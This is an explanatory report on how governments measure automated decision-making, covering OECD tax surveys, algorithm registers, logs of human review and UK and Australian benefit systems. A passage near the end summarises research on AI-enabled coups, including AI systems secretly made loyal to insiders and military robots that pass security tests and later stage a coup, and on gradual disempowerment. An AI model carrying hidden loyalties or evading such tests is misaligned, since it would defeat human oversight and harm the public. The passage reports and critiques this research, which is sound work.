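The OECD thinks governments are cautious with generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and prefer to use it to help staff rather than to automate decisions fully. The most common use, in 20 of the 36 countries, is to help officials draft texts or find information. This supports the OECD's view for 2023 and 2024, but it covers only generative AI, not the rule-based systems that issue most automated decisions.

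Only ten of the 36 countries had measured the financial or other impact of any AI use, and only six had done so across the whole government. Yet half of the 36 said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of possible savings, so at least eight must have relied on evidence other than their own impact studies.

### AI in tax administrations

The OECD has a longer series for tax. *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) reports that the share of tax administrations using AI rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2023. The report covers 58 administrations, so 69 per cent is 40 of them. There is no figure for 2014 because the first survey did not ask about AI.

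The data come from the International Survey on Revenue Administration, which the OECD runs with the International Monetary Fund and three other organisations. Taking part is voluntary, and 164 administrations completed the latest round. The OECD gives the answers a general review but does not validate them.

In the same survey, another 24 per cent of administrations were introducing AI in 2023. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) adds them to the 69 per cent and reports that over 90 per cent had implemented AI or were doing so.

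Even the lower figure doesn't show that AI does a large part of the work, since 40 administrations could all use AI and each use it for very little. A different OECD report from 2025, which analysed over 200 uses of AI in government, found that adoption in tax administration was still limited, partly because of restrictions on using tax data. *OECD report finds limited AI use in tax administrations amid regulatory barriers* (Danes, 2025) summarises that report for an accountancy firm.

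The tax survey also covers robotic process automation, software that imitates an official's on-screen steps, like Canada's tool for Work-Sharing benefit reports. The OECD, which reports this separately from AI, found that the share of tax administrations using it rose from 23 per cent in 2018 to 60 per cent in 2023. This measure includes some rule-based automation but misses the most important kind, systems that calculate and issue tax assessments themselves. Those systems don't need to imitate an official's clicks, so an administration could automate nearly all its assessments and still truthfully report that it doesn't use robotic process automation.

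### What the tax technology inventory asks

A second OECD project, the Inventory of Tax Technology Initiatives, includes more direct questions about automated decisions. More than 100 tax administrations answered its 2024 survey. The OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* (2025) covers 54 of them and likewise warns that nobody has validated the answers.

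The inventory asks which online requests get an automated response "without human intervention" when they meet criteria set in advance. The OECD gives these shares of administrations:

| What happens without human intervention | Personal income tax | Corporate income tax | Value added tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new taxpayer receives a tax number | 69.2% | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Software processes a return and sends the assessment | 76.9% | 64.8% | 74.0% |
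| A taxpayer who wants a later deadline receives an answer | 26.9% | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| A taxpayer who asks for a payment arrangement receives an answer | 48.1% | 44.4% | 42.0% |

This question is better than the ones about AI because it is about full automation and applies whether the software follows fixed rules or uses a learned model. But each administration gives a single yes or no answer, so Sweden and Germany would both count as a yes despite the large gap between their automated shares for income tax.

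A "no" answer is more informative than a "yes". The percentages for personal income tax are consistent with 40 of 52 administrations sending out automated assessments. If the other 12 answered correctly, their automated share for returns filed online is zero. The share for the 40 could be anything above zero.

Nearly half of the tax administrations report that they answer requests for payment arrangements automatically, and the question covers rejections as well as approvals. This is surprising, because officials make every refusal in the British and Canadian travel schemes, and the German rule on automated tax assessments does not cover requests to pay late. Some of these administrations may let software refuse requests, but others may have answered yes because software sends the reply after an official has decided.

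#### Registration without an application

The inventory also covers whether administrations use third-party data to register or remove taxpayers automatically. The OECD's *Tax rule management and application*, which includes this question, advises readers to check the original wording because the answers may be incomplete.

According to the OECD, tax registration in some countries is part of another procedure, such as registering a company or a birth, so the parents of a newborn never apply for a tax number. One country might count this as two automated decisions and another as one, or as none if it regards the number as just a database entry.

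#### AI that helps officials decide

The inventory has a separate question about AI and administrative decisions. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026), a presentation by an OECD adviser, reports that 43.6 per cent of administrations use AI to help officials make such decisions.

The 43.6 per cent is probably a share of the administrations that use AI, not of all 54. 17 out of 39 is 43.6 per cent, and 39 out of 54 matches the OECD's statement that more than 70 per cent of the administrations use AI. If so, the share of all administrations is about 31 per cent.

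The OECD's *AI in Government*, a web page on tax administration, lists grouping similar cases and distributing them more efficiently as examples of how AI assists with decisions. These uses are decision support, and they may not even affect what the official decides. The Swedish Tax Agency's system for sorting taxpayers' comments might count as assisting with decisions, although it only determines which official reads them.

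The inventory has one figure for decisions made without human intervention and another for AI that helps humans decide. If a tax administration let a machine-learning model issue assessments on its own, neither figure would show it.

#### Figures that look like automated shares

Some of the OECD's other tax figures, such as electronic filing rates, are easy to mistake for the share of returns processed automatically. Across the 48 countries for which the OECD had data, taxpayers filed an average of 90.5 per cent of personal income tax returns electronically in 2023. As the German figures show, officials may still work on most electronically filed returns.

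The same chapter reports that 61.8 per cent of countries pay value added tax refunds "automatically" and immediately once the administration has approved them. An official may have spent weeks examining the claim before the payment went out.

Tax administrations already report in an international survey how many returns arrive on paper and how many electronically. They could also be asked how many assessments they issued without an official's involvement, although many would first have to agree on what counts as such an assessment.

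Even such a question would miss an unusual kind of automation at Denmark's tax administration. Its online system checks the changes people make to their annual tax assessment and blocks those that are inconsistent, highly improbable or in conflict with other data. The taxpayer must then change the entry or contact the administration. The checks block entries more than a million times a year, affecting over 500,000 taxpayers. The amounts people first tried to enter differ from their latest assessments by nearly 1.1 billion kroner in total.

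Blocking an entry has much the same effect as refusing it, but the administration has probably not made a formal decision that anyone could count or appeal. Few people contact the administration after it blocks their entry, which the OECD takes as a sign that the burden is small. Most people whose entries are blocked may have made a mistake, but some may have been entitled to an unusually large deduction and given up on claiming it.

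### What algorithm registers contain

Six of the 36 countries in the OECD's government survey have an open algorithm register: Canada, Estonia, France, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. All six also have a central repository, a list the government compiles to track its own uses of AI. Seven other countries have a repository but no open register.

Of these 13 countries, only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to report their AI uses to the repository. Reporting is voluntary in the other ten, so the OECD doubts that the open registers are complete.

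The OECD describes three of these lists in some detail:

| List | Number of entries | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Over 1,300 algorithms | Details such as the algorithm's purpose and whom to contact about it |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 131 records | A description, who is responsible, the risks and how the organisation limits them |
| Estonian repository | Almost 170 AI uses at nearly 60 institutions | A description, the institution and its partners, the type of AI, the area it affects and its status |

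The Dutch register has about ten times as many entries as the British one, but this doesn't mean the Netherlands automates ten times as much. Dutch authorities may register more of their systems or divide one process into several entries. An algorithm that issues millions of traffic fines could also take up a single entry, just as one that helps an office sort its post could.

The number of entries in a register can be a misleading guide to how many decisions are automated. If the automated processes in the Swedish count were listed in a register, the three largest agencies would account for 41 per cent of the entries but 80 per cent of the automated decisions. Calculating the automated share of decisions from a register would require knowing how many cases each listed system handles and how many of those cases involve an official.

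A register can also grow without any new automation. When a government makes registration compulsory, agencies have to list systems they have used for years, so those entries reflect compliance with the law. The OECD expects European countries to improve their scores as the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act take effect.

Despite these problems, registers have an important advantage over surveys about AI. They can include programs that apply fixed rules, because those programs are also algorithms. For example, the software for Swedish parental benefit would belong in an algorithm register, but not in a repository that lists only AI.

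A complete register could also save auditors a lot of work. With one, Riksrevisionen could have asked each agency how many decisions its listed systems made, without first compiling its own list.

#### Duties that apply to decisions

Some transparency rules are more closely tied to decisions than registers are. French law requires authorities to tell people when a decision about them was based on an algorithm, and to explain it. An authority that follows this rule has to know which of its decisions the rule covers, so it should be able to count them. The total would probably include decisions in which an official also took part.

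Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they introduce an automated decision system, and to publish the result. The assessment is one of the few instruments designed specifically for systems that make decisions. But because departments complete it before the system runs, it can contain at most a forecast of how many decisions the system will make.

Only 14 of the 36 countries require a risk assessment before an agency starts using an AI system, and 11 audit systems already in use. An audit would be a good time to record how many cases the system handled and how often an official changed the result.

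#### Lists made by outsiders

Researchers also compile their own lists. A University of Antwerp website maps the AI tools that tax administrations use, and visitors can report missing ones. According to the site, tax administrations have increasingly used machine learning since 2004, and AI now supports every function they perform. The second claim could be true even if no single administration used AI for all its functions.

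Outsiders can find systems that a government has not disclosed. But they will find more of them in countries where authorities publish a lot or where many people are looking, so a map of their findings is better for discovering which systems exist than for comparing countries.

### What a test user can see

The European Union's eGovernment Benchmark also compares how well member states provide public services online. According to Capgemini's *eGovernment Benchmark Method Paper 2020-2023* (2023), it relies mainly on mystery shopping, in which evaluators go through a service as an ordinary user would. Automated tools test the websites as well.

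The benchmark's questions cover automated and proactive services, such as a family allowance paid without an application. But it rates services without counting the people who receive them or the decisions behind them. A country where most parents receive the allowance automatically could get the same rating as one where many still have to apply because their data are incomplete.

Mystery shoppers also see only the user's side of a service, so they can tell whether they had to fill in a form but not whether an official looked at it afterwards. Waiting time is weak evidence, since even fully automated decisions can take days, as they do for Swedish parental benefit.

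The OECD's Digital Government Index has a similar limitation. It ranks 42 countries on six aspects of digital government, including proactiveness, according to Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026). The index rates policies and initiatives, so South Korea's first place does not mean that it automates a larger share of its decisions than other countries.

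### Why asking about AI misses most automation

In Sweden in 2019, rule-based systems made every automated decision, so a survey that asked only about AI would have missed them all. Seven of the 13 agencies would have answered no, and the other six would have answered yes because they used AI for other purposes.

The same problem appears when one compares decision processes whose automated share is known:

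| Decision process | Automated share | Does the authority use AI? | Does software decide any cases alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish personal income tax (2019) | 89.7% | Yes, to sort taxpayers' comments | Yes |
| German income tax (2024) | 16.7% | Yes in at least one state, for research and summaries | Yes |
| Canadian visitor visas | 0% | Yes, to derive some of the sorting rules | No |

All three authorities would answer yes to the question about AI, although the automated share ranges from zero to almost 90 per cent. Asking whether software decides any cases alone would distinguish Canadian visas from the other two, but not Sweden from Germany.

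The opposite error is also possible, because people disagree about what AI is. The OECD says on its tax administration web page that tax authorities are experienced in using AI, "especially for classic rules-based approaches". An administration that agrees could report its old risk rules as AI, while another with identical software answers no. The finance minister of Baden-Württemberg reportedly made the same mistake when he attributed the state's automated tax cases to AI.

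This makes the rise from 9 to 69 per cent harder to interpret. Much of it is probably real, since tax administrations have many new chatbots and fraud detection models. But AI also became far more fashionable between 2016 and 2023, and some administrations may have started to use the term for software they already had.

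## Why do measured shares differ so much?

Software alone handled 16.7 per cent of German income tax cases in 2024 and about 82 per cent of the decisions that 13 Swedish agencies made in 2019. Both figures can be right, because the German one covers a single decision process and the Swedish one combines decisions on matters ranging from tax to driving licences.

This difference in coverage doesn't explain the gap. The gap is wider for income tax alone, because the automated share for Swedish income tax was 89.7 per cent. Part of the gap is probably real, since the Swedish software seems to stop far fewer returns. Another part may arise because many German employees file no return and so aren't counted in the total. If German tax offices doubled the number of assessments by sending them to these employees too, and software handled all the extra ones, the automated share would rise from about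 17 to about 58 per cent, but officials would have just as much work as before.

### One agency with three correct figures

A hypothetical benefit agency shows how much the measured share depends on how it is calculated. The agency makes one million decisions a year in three processes: it recalculates every recipient's payment annually from new income data, it decides new applications, and its officials sometimes withdraw a benefit where the law leaves them a choice.

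| Process | Decisions | Fully automated | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly recalculations | 900,000 | 891,000 | 99% |
| Applications | 90,000 | 36,000 | 40% |
| Discretionary withdrawals | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All decisions | 1,000,000 | 927,000 | 92.7% |

The agency could truthfully publish any of these figures:

- 92.7 per cent, the share of all its decisions;
- 36 per cent, the share without the recalculations (36,000 out of 100,000);
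- about 46 per cent, the plain average of the three processes.

The first figure is useful for planning staffing levels because it shows how much of the agency's output needs an official. The second better shows who decides whether a person gets or keeps the benefit. The plain average describes a typical process rather than a typical decision.

The recalculations also hide changes in the other processes. If better software raised the automated share of applications from 40 to 60 per cent, another 18,000 applicants a year would get a decision that no official had looked at, but the overall share would rise only from 92.7 to 94.5 per cent. If the share for recalculations fell from 99 to 97 per cent in the same year, the overall share would not change.

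An agency's automated share can depend on which cases it counts. Norway's student loan fund reports a share of 88 per cent for all its cases but 73.8 per cent for applications for student support.

### What the agency counts as one decision

If the invented agency recalculated payments monthly instead of yearly, it would make 10.8 million recalculations. Its automated share would rise from 92.7 to 98.4 per cent, even though the software would have taken over no work from officials.

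The agency can also count one application as several decisions. Suppose that in the 54,000 applications that go to officials, the official decides whether the person qualifies and the software then calculates the amount. Counting each application as one decision gives an automated share of 40 per cent, but counting eligibility and amount separately gives 70 per cent, because software made 126,000 of the resulting 180,000 decisions.

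A legal definition can instead lower the figure. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK data protection regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says software may not be making a decision of its own if it merely applies a simple rule set by a human. Its example is a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. Applying this idea strictly to Sweden might remove many of the 121 million automated decisions from the count, because they all came from rule-based systems.

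The regulator probably does not intend this. The same guidance lists setting someone's tax and approving a benefit as outcomes that make a decision significant. It also requires "some kind of evaluation or analysis of personal information", and checking a parent's income and insurance could well qualify. But two careful statisticians could still disagree about how to classify a rule-based benefit, and their figures would then differ enormously.

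### Which cases are in the total

The automated share depends on the total number of cases, which can change faster than the software does. In Baden-Württemberg, the automated share of income tax cases rose from 12.61 per cent in 2022 to 12.88 per cent in 2023 and 15.93 per cent in 2024, according to *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), a fact sheet on the state's tax offices by Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg. Over the same period, the number of cases the offices completed grew from 4.12 million to 4.69 million.

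If the percentages apply to those totals, software completed about 520,000 cases without an official in 2022 and 747,000 in 2024. The number of cases that involved an official also rose by 9 per cent, from about 3.60 million to 3.94 million. A reader who saw only the percentages would probably assume that officials were handling fewer cases.

Appeals can also change how a case is counted. When someone appeals an automatic fine, an official looks at it for the first time. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human intervention after an automated decision from human involvement in making it. By that distinction, the fine stays automated even if the official cancels it. But an agency whose system records only the last person to handle a case would count it as manual, so its automated share would fall whenever more people appealed.

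### Whether partly automated decisions count

Software calculates the payment for every application the invented agency receives, so the agency could also report that 100 per cent of its applications are "partially or fully automated", the measure Canada reports for its unemployment insurance claims.

Figures for the same industry can differ widely depending on the degree of automation they count. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's likely effects, cites a 2024 Bank of England survey of British financial firms in which 55 per cent of AI applications involved automated decision-making but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey counted AI applications, not decisions, so neither figure measures the share of decisions that were automated, but a headline could use either one to describe how far the industry had automated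 its decisions.

In the same document, the regulator reports that 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The regulator thinks the figures are low partly because many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", since a person remains involved. Whether that description is accurate depends on what the person does.

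### Software that selects what officials see

The automated share reflects how many cases went to an official but not how those cases were selected. Two agencies that each send 60 per cent of their claims to officials would both report an automated share of 40 per cent, even if one selects those claims at random and the other uses a risk score. In the second agency, however, software also influences the claims that officials decide, because it determines whose claims they see.

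The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) selects some claims in this way. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, can ask for an advance payment. Since about 2022, the department has used a machine-learning model to predict which of these requests are fraudulent, according to the legal magazine Counsel. The model gives each claimant a risk score based on past fraudulent claims, and staff review claimants who score above a threshold.

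The department says that a caseworker always looks at all the available information before deciding. The flagged requests would therefore count as human decisions. But as with Canadian visa applications, the sorting may influence the official. People tend to trust a computer's output, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department's own assessment of the model did not discuss this bias.

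In German tax offices, the software also selects which points in a return an official examines, except in the random sample, which officials must check in full.

In *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), the Rhineland-Palatinate state audit office (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz) tested whether officials did so in 488 randomly selected assessments at four tax offices. The auditors found deficiencies in 293 of them (60 per cent), including wrong assessments and facts that officials had not properly established. Officials had taken steps to investigate the facts in only one case in five. They sometimes accepted doubtful claims about the distance to work or the number of working days, which are easy to check. The auditors saw no sign that officials had examined these cases in more depth than ordinary ones.

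The tax authority replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them on the random sample, and that officials were now correcting more returns. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems. Bavaria's finance ministry decided against special quality teams and relied on training and meetings with managers. By June 2025 the state's auditors considered their concerns largely met, according to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), though the ministry had described its measures but not their results.

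The Autofallquote counts all of these returns as cases involving an official. The weak checks also affect the automated cases, because the groups that revise the risk rules rely mostly on data from the random sample. If officials miss the same errors as the software, the software will appear to miss very little.

Officials can influence automated decisions too. German tax offices use what they know about a taxpayer to assign the case to a risk class. The class helps determine how closely they check later returns and is meant to make full automation easier (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements*, 2021). An official's earlier judgement of a taxpayer can therefore help a later return pass without any official looking at it.

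### Officials who only confirm a result

An official who approves whatever the software suggests formally takes part in the decision but doesn't affect the outcome. If the count is meant to show how often human judgement affects outcomes, listing such a decision as manual is a measurement error. Suppose that officials at the invented agency simply approve the software's suggestion in 30,000 of the 54,000 applications they receive. The published share for applications is still 40 per cent, but software effectively decides 73 per cent of them.

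Nobody has measured how often, across a government, decisions described as decision support are in practice automated. The best British evidence comes from private employers, whom the data protection regulator, the ICO, questioned about software that scores job applicants. Most of them called it decision support because a manager made the final selection. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that many of these decisions were in practice solely automated. Managers looked carefully at candidates with high scores and often rejected those with low scores without reading their answers.

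So the same process can give some people a real review and others none. The people whom the software rates worst are the least likely to have a human consider them. A public authority might differ from an employer with hundreds of applications for one job, but an official with a long queue is under similar pressure.

Self-reports are inconclusive. The regulator's impact assessment cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations that use AI said they check its output, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. But the employers in the recruitment study would probably have said they checked too.

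There is also experimental evidence that people follow a score even when it doesn't help them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a model's score, so seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

Automated decisions can be better supervised than decisions that involve an official. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, argues that someone who monitors an automated process and can step in may provide better oversight than someone who approves each case with little scrutiny. The automated share would be 100 per cent under the first arrangement and zero under the second.

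### The UK's medical matching tool

One British benefit system shows how hard it is to tell from published information whether review is real. Employment and Support Allowance is for people whose disability or health condition limits how much they can work. Applicants describe their condition in their own words, and the department has to match the description to a condition on its official list. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, the tool's entry in the UK's algorithm register, describes the process:

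1. The applicant types a condition, such as "chronic fatigue", into the online form.
2. A small language model turns the words into a list of 384 numbers that represents their meaning, and compares it with the conditions on the department's list.
3. Software registers the claim under the closest match.
4. An official, whom the department calls an agent, reviews the case, checks the code for the condition and corrects it if necessary.
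5. The agent decides whether to award the benefit.

The tool only supports decisions, so the automated share for these awards stays at zero however fast or accurate it becomes. But the department is not entirely clear about who decides. It writes in one place that only an agent makes the decision, and in another that the eligibility decision is made "by the system - with the agent overseeing".

The first version, introduced in July 2020, matched conditions by comparing spellings. It matched chronic fatigue to chronic renal failure and a partly amputated foot to partial sight, and got only 35 per cent of conditions right. The language model replaced it in 2024 and was right in 87 per cent of 360 test cases. The department now reports average monthly accuracy of 91.4 per cent. Together, the two versions had processed over 780,000 cases by early 2025 and saved 42,500 hours, a little over three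 minutes per case.

The department's risk assessment lists the possibility that human review "is not meaningful". To prevent this, the department trains staff not to simply accept the result and gives agents an on-screen task to check the code. The Computer Weekly opinion article *Everything, everywhere, all at once* treats the warning as a sign that superficial human involvement will spread through public services and that the legal protections for automated decisions won't cover it.

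The warning does not show that agents accept wrong codes. The organisation may have listed the risk as a precaution, and agents had little reason to trust the first version, which was wrong about two thirds of the time. But an agent who finds the newer version correct nine times out of ten will eventually be inclined to skip the check, even though about 8,600 of every 100,000 codes still need correcting.

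The department could find out by comparing the suggested codes with the final ones, but it publishes no correction rate for the new version. It also does not normally log what applicants typed, because the text may contain sensitive information, though it raised the level of logging for a few hours to collect test cases. Staff were also due to verify a sample of matches from the new version, but had not done so when the department published the entry in February 2025. The department said this was because the operational side seemed content with the accuracy.

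The department doesn't explain how it calculates the 91.4 per cent. If it counts every code that agents leave unchanged as correct, careless agents would make the tool look more accurate, and the department could not use the figure to detect the risk it has identified.

### Benefits that stop without a decision

When someone misses a deadline, for example by forgetting to send a form, the system can close the case and end their payment or application. The agency may not record this as a decision, in which case it is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the automated share.

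In Sweden, the Transport Agency's software dismisses applications for a learner's permit if documents such as the eyesight certificate are still missing after up to a month. Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, found that these dismissals had increased. Some applicants may have changed their minds, while others may not have understood what was missing.

A lapsed benefit does more damage than a lapsed application, because the person may depend on the money. Suppose the invented agency requires all recipients to confirm their income once a year, and stops paying 20,000 people who do not reply. Its officials withdraw another 10,000 benefits after considering each case. The agency can truthfully report that it automates no withdrawals, although two thirds of the people who lost their benefit did so without an official looking at their case.

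Adding the 20,000 lapses to the total would raise the overall figure only from 92.7 to 92.8 per cent, so an agency has to publish them separately for anyone to notice. Denmark's tax website raises a related problem because it blocks improbable entries before they can become requests that someone could refuse.

### What logs can show about human review

A case system can record how long an official had a case open, which documents they opened, and whether they changed the software's suggestion. These records could distinguish many real reviews from mere confirmations. An agent who approves a medical code after four seconds without opening the applicant's description has almost certainly not checked it.

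| Measure | Sign of mere confirmation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Far less time than a competent check takes | Easy cases are quick, and an open case may mean that the official is on the phone |
| Records opened | The official decides without opening the evidence | Opening a document doesn't mean reading or understanding it |
| Override rate | Officials change far fewer results than the software gets wrong | Officials may change correct results and leave wrong ones |

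The override rate, the share of suggestions that officials change, means little without an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human review of software built by AI, recommends comparing the two. An operator who never overrides software that makes mistakes is not really reviewing anything, but the same override rate of zero is reasonable if the software is always right.

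Even an override rate that is close to the software's error rate can mislead. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions and 90 are wrong. One official corrects 80 of the wrong ones and changes nothing else. Another leaves all 90 errors in place and changes 80 suggestions that were right. Both have an override rate of 8 per cent, but 10 errors remain in the first official's cases and 170 in the second's. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about high correction rates and recommends that someone also review individual cases.

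The log itself may be unreliable. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz found that tax offices had recorded taxpayers' original entries incorrectly in almost 40 per cent of the cases examined, and that officials had not marked their own changes. Nobody could have calculated a reliable override rate from those data. Officials may also change their behaviour once they know what managers measure, for instance by leaving a case open for two minutes before approving it.

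Tests can fill some of these gaps. An authority can ask officials to record their own judgement before they see the software's suggestion, then count how often the two differ. It can also plant errors. If a manager inserted 100 wrong medical codes and agents caught 60, the agents would probably miss many real errors too. The manager would have to correct the other 40 before they affected anyone's claim. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar exercise. It also suggests logging the reasons for overrides and giving reviewers a manageable number of cases.

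Most systems ask officials for a reason only when they disagree with the software, which makes agreeing easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason either way and auditing a sample of the agreements. This takes time, so an authority that introduced the software to save three minutes per case may lose much of the saving.

None of these measures shows whether an official was free to disagree. An official might read every document, conclude that the software is wrong and still approve its result because a manager discourages exceptions. The log would show a careful review and no override. Finding such cases requires interviewing staff or examining individual files closely.

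### The minimum facts behind a published share

A reader needs at least these facts to interpret an automated share:

- the authority, the period and the decision processes that the figure covers, including any with no automation;
- the unit, such as a case, a decision or a person, and whether follow-up steps count separately;
- the number of fully automated decisions and the total, for each process and not only overall;
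- where the authority puts partly automated decisions, including cases that an official corrects and returns to the software;
- the outcomes, with refusals, withdrawals and lapsed cases shown separately;
- how cases reach an official, and how many of them the authority draws at random;
- how often officials change a result that software suggested, and how the authority checks that they review it.

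The invented agency could report in a short statement that software alone made 891,000 of its 900,000 recalculations, 36,000 of its 90,000 decisions on applications and none of its 10,000 withdrawals, and that another 20,000 people lost the benefit because they did not confirm their income. It would still have to explain how it chooses which applications go to officials and what those officials do with them, which is harder to put into numbers.

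## Does a higher automated share mean that fewer people control the state?

A higher automated share does not by itself mean that fewer people control the state. It means that officials take part in fewer individual decisions, so they have fewer chances to refuse an order they think is wrong. Control becomes more concentrated only if a few people can also change the software and nobody else can stop them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software sent unlawful debt demands to hundreds of thousands of people while staff objected, but legal challenges eventually ended the scheme and the government promised to refund the money.

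### The power to refuse

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders. Suppose a minister wants to cut off benefits in a region that voted for the opposition. If caseworkers decide every claim, the minister needs hundreds of them to cooperate. Some may refuse, work slowly, or ask for written instructions, and one may leak the order to a newspaper. If software decides the claims, the minister needs only the people who can change the rule, and the change takes effect in every case at once.

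If software decides a share *a* of all cases, and a share *r* of officials refuse to apply an unlawful rule, the refusals hold up (1 − *a*) × *r* of the cases. With a million cases a year and one official in ten refusing, refusals hold up 100,000 cases without automation, 10,000 when software decides 90 per cent of cases, and 1,000 when it decides 99 per cent. These estimates are probably too high, because managers can pass the cases to more obedient colleagues.

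Two papers on advanced AI take this argument much further. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that very capable AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them, so they no longer need human supporters.
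- People who run AI projects secretly make the systems loyal to themselves. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

An automated share could at most help track the replacement of staff, and only if it covered soldiers and police officers as well as tax officials.

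Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no plot. They argue that states serve people's interests largely because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence in three areas:

- **Tax revenue:** A government that lives off its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI systems produced most of the taxable income, it would have less reason to, as in some states that live off oil.
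- **Security:** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that badly harms the population they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both limits.
- **Law:** People write, interpret and enforce laws. AI could take over much of this work and make the law too complex for people to follow.

The point about tax concerns who earns the money. Germany could automate every income tax assessment and still depend on workers to earn the income it taxes, so the Autofallquote doesn't measure this kind of dependence.

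Kulveit and colleagues also explain why governments would want to replace officials with AI. AI is cheaper and faster, and rival states may adopt it first. It could also give governments more control, because AI systems that work as intended don't build their own power base, take bribes or challenge orders out of conviction. The result might look like good government for a while, with less crime and better public services.

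Davidson and colleagues fear that a handful of people would end up in control, while Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody might, because politicians could come to rely on AI so heavily that they lose influence along with the voters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Most of today's automated decisions come from rule-based systems that did not need such progress, so a high automated share is not evidence that these scenarios have begun.

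### From caseworkers to system designers

An older account fits today's systems better. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how discretion moved from Dutch caseworkers to the people who design the software. They distinguish three kinds of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet applicants and have a lot of freedom to decide. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials mostly enter data and the computer largely determines the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases, and the remaining staff design the systems, manage them, or deal with questions and objections.

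Dutch student grants went through all three stages. Officials once had to estimate the incomes of parents who kept poor accounts, and they sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student could afford university too. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

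Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a fine. If the driver got a fine and didn't pay, the case went to a prosecutor, who could lower the fine or drop the case, and then to a judge. All three could decide that a fine was unreasonable. Since then, software has issued most camera fines without an officer, prosecutor or judge. Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law no longer let prosecutors reduce a fine because a road sign had been missing.

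The designers also have discretion, because they have to decide what vague terms in a law mean. The student grant software contained one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court rejected. That interpretation applied to every student the rules covered, whereas a caseworker's misreading would have affected only that caseworker's cases.

Bovens and Zouridis see this mainly as a problem of political accountability. Unelected designers effectively write rules, and Dutch politicians never openly debated whether the change was desirable.

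Their account supports the claim that fewer people exercise discretion, but these people are not necessarily the rulers. Control may move down to technical staff instead of up to a minister. It can also stay divided, as in Germany, where the federal and state finance ministries jointly set the risk rules for tax returns.

### How automation can constrain rulers

Bovens and Zouridis also make the case for automation. With software, no official looks out of the window to see whether an applicant came by car, and when the software applies the law exactly, nobody's likes or dislikes affect the result. They call this the "zenith" of legal and rational authority.

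The same rules can constrain a minister. Suppose a minister phones a tax office and asks for a harsh assessment of a journalist's return. An official with enough discretion can do this quietly and find a legal reason for it. A rule-based system has no rule for singling out the journalist, so someone would have to add one or override the result, and either would probably leave more evidence than a phone call.

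But a minister who cannot target one journalist may be able to target a group, for instance with a special levy on small newspapers. If the government has a majority in parliament, the levy may even be lawful, and software will apply the unfair law more reliably than officials would. Fixed rules also offer less protection if the public cannot see them. German tax offices keep their risk rules secret, so outsiders could not easily detect a political change to them.

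Software can also leave better records than officials do. An agency that keeps old versions of its software can establish which rule applied on a given day and who changed it, and auditors can rerun past cases. Finding out why an official refused a claim five years ago is much harder. But someone has to keep and review these records, and Swedish agencies did little to check their fully automated decisions even when they had no reason to hide anything.

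Courts and parliaments can still intervene, and automation can make their decisions more effective. When a court rejects a legal interpretation built into the software, the agency can correct every affected case without retraining thousands of officials. This only works if the agency changes the software, which did not always happen in Australia.

The Australian example is the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that checks whether jobseekers attend appointments and look for work. Its software kept applying an old rule after the law changed, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. It unlawfully cancelled 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025). InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the responsible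 department had draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024 but kept the system running. A caseworker who had read the new law might have questioned the next cancellation.

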